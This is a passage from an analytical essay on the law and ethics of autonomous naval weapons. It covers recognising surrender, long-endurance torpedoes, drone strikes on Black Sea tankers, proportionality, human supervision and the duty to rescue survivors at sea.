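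Sparrow describes a standard for the machine's reliability that falls between the actual record of human fighters and perfection. Under this standard, the machine must do as well as people would if they made every reasonable effort. He argues that anyone who grounds the rule in the rights of people who have surrendered should demand at least this much, because those people are owed no less when a navy sends a robot. He leaves open whether machines should meet a higher standard.

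A surrender beacon would remove most of the guesswork in recognizing when a warship has surrendered. Warships would carry a transmitter with an agreed signal, and every autonomous weapon would hold its fire on receiving it. This is more realistic at sea than on land, where every infantry unit and militia would need a transmitter. The same idea could protect a warship that has become a hospital ship.

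But a beacon only removes the need to recognize other signals if states agree that it is the only way to surrender to an autonomous craft. A white flag would then not protect a crew whose beacon had failed, and a beacon is most likely to fail on a ship that has just been hit. An autonomous craft also can't take prisoners, and Sparrow thinks that a crew that has surrendered to one may fairly rejoin the war after a reasonable time if nobody comes to collect them. Their enemies might then begin to treat every surrender to a machine as a trick.

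Beacons help even less with ships that are *hors de combat* through damage, because a listing ship with no power may be unable to signal. Sparrow and Lucas hold that morally, if perhaps not legally, a ship is no longer a proper target once it can't fight. People can sometimes recognise that a ship is in this state from what they know of ships and crews. Canning's rule would spare such a ship, but without that rule a machine would have to tell a disabled ship from a silent warship that still has one working missile launcher.

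### A torpedo that waits for days

Sparrow and Lucas use a torpedo to explain why the time between launch and impact matters. If a crewed submarine fires at an enemy warship that surrenders while the torpedo is on its way, the warship's destruction is a tragedy but not a crime. The captain attacked a lawful target and could not have known that it would surrender. If the submarine fires after the warship has clearly surrendered, that is a war crime.

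Sparrow estimates from unclassified figures that an American Mk 48 torpedo might take as long as 40 minutes to reach its maximum range. A crew could surrender in that time, yet nobody thinks a torpedo must be able to recognise a white flag. He says a weapon like this, sent against a few targets that someone has just observed, is on a "tight leash", while a UUV sent to attack all military shipping in a wide area is on a "long leash".

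The obvious defence of letting the craft wait a long time after launch is that the officer who launches it takes responsibility for a small risk of attacking a surrendered ship, whether the wait is long or short. The risk need not grow in proportion to the wait, because surrendered ships are eventually taken into custody and leave the area. Navies also lawfully lay moored mines, which can wait a long time for a target and cannot recognise surrender.

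Sparrow replies that if precautions are owed to the particular people under attack, a calculation made weeks earlier about ships in general may not be enough, because nobody has checked whether *this* ship has surrendered. He also points out that the law forbids ordering that there be no survivors. An officer who sends out a craft that cannot recognise surrender may not intend to leave no survivors, but he is still using a weapon that gives some crews no way to save themselves.

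Sparrow also sees a problem with calling the craft a weapon. Launching a weapon is launching an attack, so if the craft might strike any of fifty ships, the officer who launches it has arguably attacked all fifty. The more ships there are, the more likely it is that one of them has surrendered. Someone defending the craft's use could avoid this problem by treating it as a platform that makes its own attacks, but then it is unclear who is responsible for a wrongful attack. Sparrow ends up "conflicted" about the long leash.

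For a weapon that waits for days, the word "tragedy" seems right only if the officer who sent it had good reason to expect no surrenders in the area. He may have such reason when hunting submerged submarines, where Sparrow thinks the question of surrender seldom arises, but not when releasing a craft near a fleet that is losing a battle. An officer who knows that surrenders are likely there, and that the craft will fail to recognize them, is closer to the captain who fires on a white flag, although he is reckless and does not intend the result.

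### Merchant ships and the Black Sea

A merchant ship is usually protected, but it can become a lawful target because of its cargo or conduct, for example if it is carrying troops or, in the words of the *San Remo Manual*, "otherwise making an effective contribution to military action". Sparrow and Lucas think autonomous weapons are poorly suited to judging whether this has happened, partly because they are unlikely to be able to stop and search a ship.

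A ship's conduct can be as hard to interpret as its cargo. McLaughlin recalls Charles Fryatt, a British merchant captain who tried to ram a German submarine in 1915. A German court treated him as a civilian who had fought illegally, and he was executed. McLaughlin argues that the court wrongly applied the rules of land war, since merchant crews may resist capture at sea and become prisoners of war if caught. But resisting exposes the ship to attack, and a machine would have to distinguish a ship trying to ram from one turning clumsily out of the way.

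The strikes on shipping in the Black Sea since late 2025 show that whether a ship is a lawful target can depend on facts that no sensor detects. On 28 November 2025 the SBU used Sea Baby drones against the tankers *Kairos* and *Virat*, part of the "shadow fleet" that carries Russian oil despite sanctions. RUSI, a British defence think tank, counts these among the first overt, deliberate strikes on commercial ships in the war. Both tankers were empty and flew the flag of The Gambia, which is not at war.

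Wolff Heintschel von Heinegg, a German professor of international law, examines the tankers' status in the Lieber Institute's *The Ukrainian Attacks Against Gambian-Flagged Oil Tankers in the Black Sea* (2025). A neutral flag is only preliminary evidence of neutral status. The tankers were enemy merchant ships if Russia's government employed or directed them, and he sees good reasons to assume it did. Even then, Ukraine could normally only capture them, or sink them after taking their crews and papers to safety. It could lawfully attack them outright only if they were military objectives.

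Lawyers disagree about whether earning oil revenue for Russia makes a tanker a lawful target. Heintschel von Heinegg doubts that this is an effective contribution to Russia's military action. The United States has long held that whatever sustains an enemy's war effort is also a target, and on that view both tankers qualify. Heintschel von Heinegg suggests that other governments may be coming to accept the American position, because so few protested. That is weak evidence, since many of those governments support Ukraine and had political reasons not to object.

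Ukraine itself has since made a similar argument. In a letter to the International Maritime Organization in June 2026, its deputy prime minister questioned whether the shadow fleet's work is purely commercial, and accused Russia of attacking 59 merchant ships since the full-scale invasion. The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine argues Russia's shadow fleet should be treated as military targets* describes a Russian gas tanker that journalists found fitted with heavy machine guns behind sandbags. Such guns might be meant to ward off drones or for some more aggressive purpose, and their appearance doesn't show which.

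Ships in neighbouring waters can differ greatly in status. In July 2026 Ukrainian crews struck roughly 90 Russian vessels in the Sea of Azov in a week to cut off fuel for occupied Crimea, according to KATC's *The Last Thing a Russian Tanker Sees*. Supplying fuel to a garrison is much closer to a military contribution than earning export revenue is. The same month, two drones hit the *Nordic Zenith* off Russia's Black Sea coast. MarineLink's *Oil Tanker Attacked by Drone in the Black Sea* (2026) carried a Reuters story in which sources said ExxonMobil had chartered the ship. It was due to load at a terminal that handles about 80% of Kazakhstan's oil exports, and nobody has publicly established who attacked it. A radar silhouette would not distinguish the ship from a tanker collecting Russian oil nearby.

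Ships' destinations cause the same trouble. *Rocking the boat* (2026), from the Polish think tank OSW, reports that in mid-November Russia attacked ships in Romanian territorial waters that were bound for Ukrainian ports. But The Insider's *Drones attack three commercial vessels off the coast of Romania* (2026) found that three ships hit there by drones on the 14th were all heading for a port in Moldova. Romania is not a party to the war, so an attack in its waters would be unlawful wherever the ships were going, but on the high seas their destination could matter a good deal.

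People steer Ukraine's sea drones, and there is no public evidence that a machine chose any of these merchant ships, so the mistakes and disputed decisions are human ones and do not test machine judgement. The campaign does show that whether a merchant ship is a lawful target depends on contracts, ownership, cargo and destination, and that even lawyers with time to study a case disagree. Better software alone will not solve this, because a craft watching a tanker from two miles away lacks the information it would need.

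A navy could do the research ashore and give the craft a list of named ships to attack. The craft would then only have to recognise them, which is a much better task for a machine. But a tanker's charterer and cargo can change with every voyage, so the list might be out of date three weeks after a submarine sailed.

### Weighing the harm

Once a machine has identified a lawful target, it must still assess whether the attack is proportionate. The law usually counts only harm to civilians in this assessment, but Sparrow and Lucas hold that the lives of enemy combatants also matter morally. Their example is an attack on a base full of soldiers who pose no immediate threat, when the attacker knows that the enemy has agreed to surrender the next day. Such an attack might kill no civilians and still be wrong, because the soldiers' deaths would achieve almost nothing.

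Weighing civilian harm against military gain is in some ways easier at sea, since many attacks on warships endanger no civilians. Sparrow and Lucas add that naval battles involve fewer units with fewer options, so it is more plausible that a computer could work out what sinking a particular ship would gain.

Counting enemy lives makes it harder to weigh the harm. It is difficult to predict whether a missile will damage a ship or sink it, which could be the difference between ten deaths and two hundred. Lawyers also disagree about whom to count. McLaughlin does not count the civilian crew of a navy's supply ship as collateral damage. He acknowledges a rival view on which proportionality does apply to them, though the gain from disabling the ship will usually far outweigh the harm. The International Transport Workers' Federation, which represents seafarers, rejects this reasoning for merchant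 crews. It condemned the tanker strikes and insisted that civilian seafarers must never be treated as targets, according to gCaptain's *Black Sea Tanker Attacks Put Civilian Seafarers at Risk, ITF Warns*. A programmer would have to choose between these positions before the craft left port.

Damage to the sea is even harder to weigh. Wind and tides spread wreckage and oil, marine ecosystems are complex, and people disagree about what a coral reef or a spawning ground is worth. In 2026 a burning Russian gas tanker drifted without its crew towards the coast of Libya, with 450 tons of heavy fuel and 250 tons of diesel aboard, according to a Russian spokeswoman quoted by DW. Anyone planning to attack such a ship would have to consider the harm to a coastline that might be hundreds of miles away.

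Sparrow and Lucas conclude that computers will probably be unable to make these calculations for many years. They may have underrated machines on the physical part, since computers already forecast how oil drifts and could well do it better than an officer during a battle. People could settle some of the disagreement about value in advance, for example by forbidding attacks on loaded tankers near certain coasts, but a fixed rule can't anticipate every case in which the military stakes are unusually high or low.

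Sparrow and Lucas agree that proportionality is a harder problem than distinction for autonomous weapons at sea, but they disagree about whether machines can make such judgements at all. Sparrow thinks proportionality takes a detailed understanding of how the world works, which he expects machines to lack for the foreseeable future. Lucas is less pessimistic. He notes that people are not very good at these judgements either, and he regards the prospect of machines doing better as an important part of their promise.

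Lucas's position has become easier to hold as AI has improved, but his test, that a machine must follow the law at least as reliably as people do, is difficult to apply to proportionality. Testers can apply it to distinction by counting mistakes, because they can find out afterwards whether a ship was a warship or a ferry. But there is often no agreed right answer about proportionality to check against. Testers could measure how often a machine agrees with experienced officers, but that would not show that it judges better than they do, which is what Lucas hopes for.

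## What the absence of a crew changes for precautions and rescue

Sparrow and Lucas ask whether an unmanned craft, having no crew to endanger, must do more than a crewed ship to check its targets before an attack and to rescue people afterward. An attacker who is unsure of a target can often find out more before firing, and the law requires him to try, but it limits the risk he must take. Similarly, a captain must help people in the water unless doing so would seriously endanger his own ship and crew.

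### Checking a target when no crew is at risk

A captain who is unsure about a distant ship could send a boat to look, but nobody expects him to if the boat's crew would probably be killed. Sparrow and Lucas start their argument about feasible precautions from that limit.

1. Attackers must take all feasible measures to check their targets.
2. What is feasible depends partly on the danger to the people who take the measures, because there is a limit to the risk we can ask them to accept.
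3. An unmanned craft can take a dangerous measure without directly risking any life on its own side.
4. More measures are therefore feasible for an unmanned craft than for a crewed one in the same position.

An unmanned submarine might have to launch sensor buoys or surface to identify a ship. It might also have to use active sonar, which sends out a pulse of sound and picks up the echo. Active sonar can reveal more than listening alone, but other vessels can hear the pulse and work out where it came from.

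The craft might even have to wait for a person to approve each attack. Sparrow and Lucas note that this could be a reasonable precaution even if the machine were as reliable as a person. On the strongest version of the argument, waiting for approval is always feasible for a craft with no crew, so fully autonomous attacks are unethical. They suspect the argument would also apply to autonomous weapons on land and in the air.

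Sparrow and Lucas offer two replies. First, the craft has military value, so it would be unreasonable to call a precaution feasible if taking it would probably get the craft destroyed in battle. Second, friendly forces may depend on the craft. If a submarine guarding a convoy gives away its position and is sunk, sailors in the convoy may die.

The law gives the first reply some support. Just Security's *Sinking Iran's Frigate IRIS Dena and the Law of Naval Warfare* quotes the US Navy's *Commander's Handbook*, which says attackers choosing precautions may consider "the need to conserve resources and complete the mission successfully". This excuses less for a cheap boat than for a large submarine, because losing the boat would hurt the navy less. The second reply is strong for a craft that guards a convoy but much weaker for one that hunts alone, far from friendly forces.

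Both replies also apply to crewed submarines, which are valuable and may have a convoy to protect. They therefore can't justify operating an unmanned submarine with as much caution for its own safety as a crewed one. They do refute the strongest version of the argument, because a precaution can be infeasible even when no crew is at risk. But they don't refute the weaker claim that an unmanned craft must accept more danger than a crewed vessel doing the same job.

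Supporters of armed robots cannot easily reject this claim, since they often argue that robots can take more precautions before attacking. Anyone who wants to build the craft for that reason also has reason to program them to take those precautions. But a very strict rule could make unmanned craft useless for some missions. Navies might then send crewed submarines, whose captains are legally allowed to take fewer risks to check a target, and civilians could end up less safe.

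### Asking a person when the machine is unsure

Supervised autonomy is a compromise in which the craft acts alone in clear cases but refers the decision to a human supervisor whenever the risk of hitting the wrong target passes a set threshold. Sparrow and Lucas consider this a partial solution to the problems of distinction and proportionality, with serious limitations.

To decide when to consult a supervisor, the craft has to estimate its own uncertainty, which may be at least as hard as identifying the target. In the previous section's invented example, a system wrongly attacked about ten ships out of 980. A good supervisor could prevent eight of those attacks if the system were uncertain about eight and referred them, but none if it were confident about all ten, because it would refer none of them. Confident mistakes are especially likely with ships unlike any the system has encountered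 before. Testers can check how often it is wrong when it puts its confidence at 99%, but they can't test it on every ship it might encounter.

Asking a human supervisor about a target also requires a reliable connection. Sparrow and Lucas think supervised autonomy may work against an enemy who can't jam signals or attack the communications network, but they doubt it will appeal to navies in the longer term. It is a particular problem for a submarine, which would have to break radio silence whenever it was unsure of a target.

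Technology can partly solve this problem. Sparrow, McLaughlin and Howard (2017) point out in *Naval robots and rescue* that a submarine can leave behind a device that transmits a short message after the submarine has moved away. This protects the submarine, but the target may be out of range before an answer arrives. They think such technology is unlikely to let people continuously control a submarine in combat without endangering it.

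A navy would also have to decide what the craft should do if the supervisor doesn't answer. If it attacks anyway, the supervisor is no safeguard. If it holds its fire, an enemy can protect doubtful targets by jamming the signal, and a submarine that keeps silent will attack only targets it can identify with high confidence. That might be acceptable in deep water with few civilian craft, but only if the machine can reliably estimate its own uncertainty.

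### The duty of rescue in wartime

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires states to make their ships' masters help anyone in danger of being lost at sea, if they can do so without serious danger to the ship, crew or passengers. Longworth and Dalman of the Swedish Defence Research Agency write in *Rescue at Sea in Armed Conflict* that this duty continues in wartime and covers warships.

The Second Geneva Convention adds a duty specific to war. After each engagement, the warring parties must "take all possible measures" to search for and collect the shipwrecked, wounded and sick, and to search for the dead (ICRC, *Article 18*, 1949).

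The moral case for rescue begins with the fact that all seafarers may need rescuing themselves, but Sparrow and colleagues add other reasons. Families need to know what happened to their relatives and to bury them. Leaving people without hope of rescue is wrong whether or not they die. Rescuing enemies also acknowledges that they were targets only because they were combatants. Rescue usually sacrifices little military advantage, since letting sailors drown after they have lost their ship does little to win a war.

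The words "after each engagement" and "possible" both limit the duty. Sparrow and Lucas think the first phrase allows for danger, because a ship that stops to pick up survivors during a battle may well be sunk. On that reading, there is less reason for a craft with no crew to wait, and it might have to help while the fighting continues. But the law of the sea excuses a master when either the ship or the crew is in serious danger, and Longworth and Dalman conclude that this exception applies equally to unmanned craft. The case for a heavier duty is therefore stronger in ethics than in law.

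The duty of rescue was hard to apply to submarines long before anyone proposed unmanned ones. In September 1942, Allied forces attacked a German U-boat that was trying to rescue survivors of the *Laconia*, a British liner that the Germans had sunk. Admiral Karl Dönitz then ordered U-boat crews to stop all rescue attempts, including righting capsized lifeboats and handing out food and water.

At Dönitz's trial in Nuremberg, the defence argued that a submarine's security came before rescue. The tribunal held that his order not to rescue survivors broke a 1936 protocol, which required attackers to put a merchant ship's passengers and crew in a place of safety before sinking it. It did not base his sentence on this breach, because British and American submarines had followed the same practice. An unmanned submarine would still need secrecy, but its owners could not plead that a rescue would endanger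 its crew.

The *Commander's Handbook* now requires American submarines to search for and collect survivors as far as military exigencies permit. If doing so would put the submarine in undue danger or prevent it from completing its mission, the commander should report at the first opportunity where survivors may be. The ICRC's 2017 commentary on the convention, which Just Security also quotes, suggests that submarines might supply rafts, food and water. It accepts that a submarine may have to leave the area before it can safely send a message.

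On 4 March 2026 the American submarine *Charlotte* torpedoed the Iranian frigate *Dena* about 20 nautical miles off Sri Lanka, and the frigate reportedly sank within two or three minutes. It had sent a distress call, and Sri Lankan rescuers found oil, life rafts and people in the water. At least 87 people died and 32 were rescued, according to the Associated Press' *The US attack on an Iranian warship did not violate international law* (2026). The submarine did not attempt a rescue.

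An unnamed American official told the Associated Press that the United States had given Sri Lanka the ship's location after the strike. Most public reports did not indicate that *Charlotte* had called for help. Just Security found no breach even if *Charlotte* had made no call, because taking so many people aboard would probably have been impractical, rescuers arrived within the hour, and American forces almost certainly knew they were coming. Brian Finucane, a former State Department lawyer, was more cautious, saying that without more information it was hard to judge what else the Americans could have done, and that they should at least explain it.

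The finding of no breach seems reasonable, but it relies heavily on the frigate's distress call. A ship that sinks in two minutes may not have time to send one, and the submarine that sank it may then be the only vessel with a record of where the survivors are. An unmanned submarine could report their position as well as a crewed one could. The delayed transmitter is too slow for getting an attack approved, but it might be fast enough for rescue, at least in warm water.

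### A craft that cannot rescue anyone

Article 18 requires only "all possible measures," which may require nothing if the only craft near the survivors has no means of helping them. Sparrow and Lucas consider this a serious threat to the custom of rescue, because a navy could use unmanned craft to reduce the risk to its own sailors while leaving enemy sailors less likely to be rescued.

The rule also gives owners a reason to leave out rescue equipment. A craft without it will usually be lighter, faster and cheaper, and its owner also gets an excuse for leaving people in the water. It would be odd to accept that excuse from a ferry company that had removed its lifeboats to save fuel.

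Sparrow and Lucas say designers have a duty to give unmanned craft above a certain size, which they don't specify, some capacity to help with rescue. This applies especially to craft that can stay at sea for long periods. A small boat controlled from a crewed ship nearby needs this capacity less, because the ship can carry out the rescue. They want navies to act quickly, since the first few designs will shape what people expect of later ones. They also worry that engineers, unlike sailors, have little reason to fear ending up in the water themselves.

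Sparrow and Lucas describe three levels of capability. The least demanding is detecting survivors and reporting their position. Detecting a single swimmer is difficult, but an advanced craft might well find life rafts, or life jackets that emit a light or signal. Reporting usually takes little effort, though it may reveal the craft's presence to the enemy.

A more useful craft would also release life rafts and other survival equipment. A submarine might be able to do this without surfacing. The equipment would probably make the craft larger, but the same is true of crewed ships, which regulations require to carry it.

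In the most ambitious design, the craft would take survivors aboard, if necessary as prisoners. This would be realistic only for very large craft, such as a surface vessel built to replace a corvette (a small warship). Designers would have to prevent survivors from seizing or sabotaging the craft. Medical care would be almost impossible unless the survivors could treat each other. In 2017 Sparrow and colleagues suspected that all this was still beyond the available technology.

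Sparrow and Lucas suggested a further reason for requiring rescue equipment. Rescue reduces the number of deaths that add nothing to an attack's military gain, so it is harder to keep attacks proportionate when a vessel can't help survivors. They thought one might even argue that using such a vessel is unethical. This conclusion would go further than a duty on designers, because it would count against deploying a vessel without the equipment, whoever had built it.

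### Mines, torpedoes and one-way boats

One objection is that navies have long used mines, torpedoes and cruise missiles, which cannot rescue anyone, and few people have complained. Sparrow and Lucas reply that these weapons destroy themselves when they hit a target, whereas many unmanned craft fire weapons of their own and remain nearby afterwards. They add that until recently only crewed vessels and aircraft could carry out rescues, so the question of rescue did not arise for earlier weapons.

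They also consider the objection that an unmanned craft is only a tool, and that the duty of rescue belongs to the people who use it. They accept that the duty may belong to people, but argue that those people will need suitable craft to fulfil it if few crewed ships are present. Strike aircraft, for comparison, can rarely pick up survivors, but Sparrow and colleagues hold that aircrews must report survivors to nearby ships if they can.

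These replies work well for a large submarine that carries torpedoes, but less well for boats that explode on impact, which Sparrow and colleagues accept can't contribute to a rescue. If only craft that survive the attack need rescue equipment, a navy can avoid the requirement by building craft that don't survive. That would bring back, in another form, the bad incentive that Sparrow and colleagues wanted to remove.

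Longworth and Dalman avoid this difficulty by focusing on the warring party. Article 18 is addressed to the parties to the conflict, so a party with no commander on the spot must find other ways to meet the duty. Anyone planning an attack on a crewed ship or aircraft can foresee that people may end up in the water, and must prepare for their rescue. Longworth and Dalman argue that a party that makes no such preparations at least fails to ensure respect for the law, and may breach Article 18 itself.

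Their main example involves remotely controlled boats. On 2 May 2025 a Ukrainian sea drone, probably a Magura V7, hit a Russian fighter jet near a Russian naval base in the eastern Black Sea. It was the first successful strike on a fighter by an unmanned surface vessel, and another jet was reportedly hit early the next day. In December 2024 an earlier model, the Magura V5, had reportedly shot down two Russian helicopters.

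The two men from the first jet came down in the sea, and a civilian ship later rescued them. The drone could not have carried them, and the attacking side may not have to collect survivors when nearby vessels can. The rescue doesn't show that anyone had planned for it. On Longworth and Dalman's view, the attacking side should have asked before the attack who could reach the airmen. The boat's sensors might also have helped guide rescuers to them. Firing a missile would probably have revealed the boat's presence anyway, so a message about the survivors might have done Ukraine little harm.

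An armed boat that stays in the area must also be able to recognise hospital ships and other vessels collecting survivors, and keep clear of them. Longworth and Dalman add that the side under attack may have to set aside more of its own ships for rescue, since it knows the enemy's drones can't pick anyone up. This is sensible advice, but it makes the people being attacked bear part of the burden of the attacker's choice of weapon.

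Opinio Juris' *The Sea Is Still Cruel* (2017) notes that, according to the ICRC's commentary, wilfully leaving shipwrecked people without help may amount to wilful killing, a grave breach of the Geneva Conventions. It is hard to say when this applies because it is unclear what "all possible measures" requires. An operator who watches survivors through a boat's camera and tells nobody might be a plausible case. Charging an officer who sent out an autonomous submarine a month earlier would be harder, even if he knew that it could not report survivors.

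### Whether designers will include rescue equipment

The defence analyst Robbin Laird accepts only part of the case for rescue equipment. In *The Coming of Unmanned Vessels to Maritime Warfare* (2020), he agrees that information from unmanned craft can help with search and rescue, but doubts that navies will design the craft to carry out rescues themselves, except perhaps those that transport supplies for amphibious operations. He expects unmanned craft to work in a network with crewed ships, which could carry out the rescues.

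That may be enough when a crewed ship is close by, but it is little help to survivors a submarine has left in mid-ocean. The sea drone's rescue of a helicopter crew off Oman in June 2026 also shows that an unmanned vessel can take people aboard. That rescue was an easier case than the one that worried Sparrow and colleagues, because the crew were on the same side as the drone's operators and had no reason to sabotage it.

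Lawyers who support the US Navy's plans have recognised the problem. Global ECCO's *Uncrewed and Autonomous Systems*, an article intended to support the Navy's policy on unmanned craft, gives the duty to help people at sea as an example of a law written for crewed ships that is hard to apply to uncrewed ones.

Regulators of merchant shipping have been more specific. Halog's *(No) Help in Sight?* examines the International Maritime Organization's draft code for autonomous ships. Under the draft, any rescue equipment on board should work without a crew. People taken aboard should have safe accommodation until they reach land and a way to talk to the remote control centre. The draft leaves the details to the state whose flag the ship flies.

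Halog also gives a legal answer to the problem of craft that can't rescue anyone. He argues that the duty to rescue must include having suitable equipment, because the duty would be pointless if shipowners could avoid it by making no preparations. He rejects a lower standard for unmanned ships and thinks the real obstacle is cost.

His argument should apply to a naval craft that its owner calls a ship, but it is harder to apply to Ukraine's unregistered drones. The duty in Article 18 still binds Ukraine as a party to the war. The International Maritime Organization's safety rules generally exempt warships, so an unmanned freighter may have to carry rescue equipment that its flag state's navy could leave off an armed craft of the same size.
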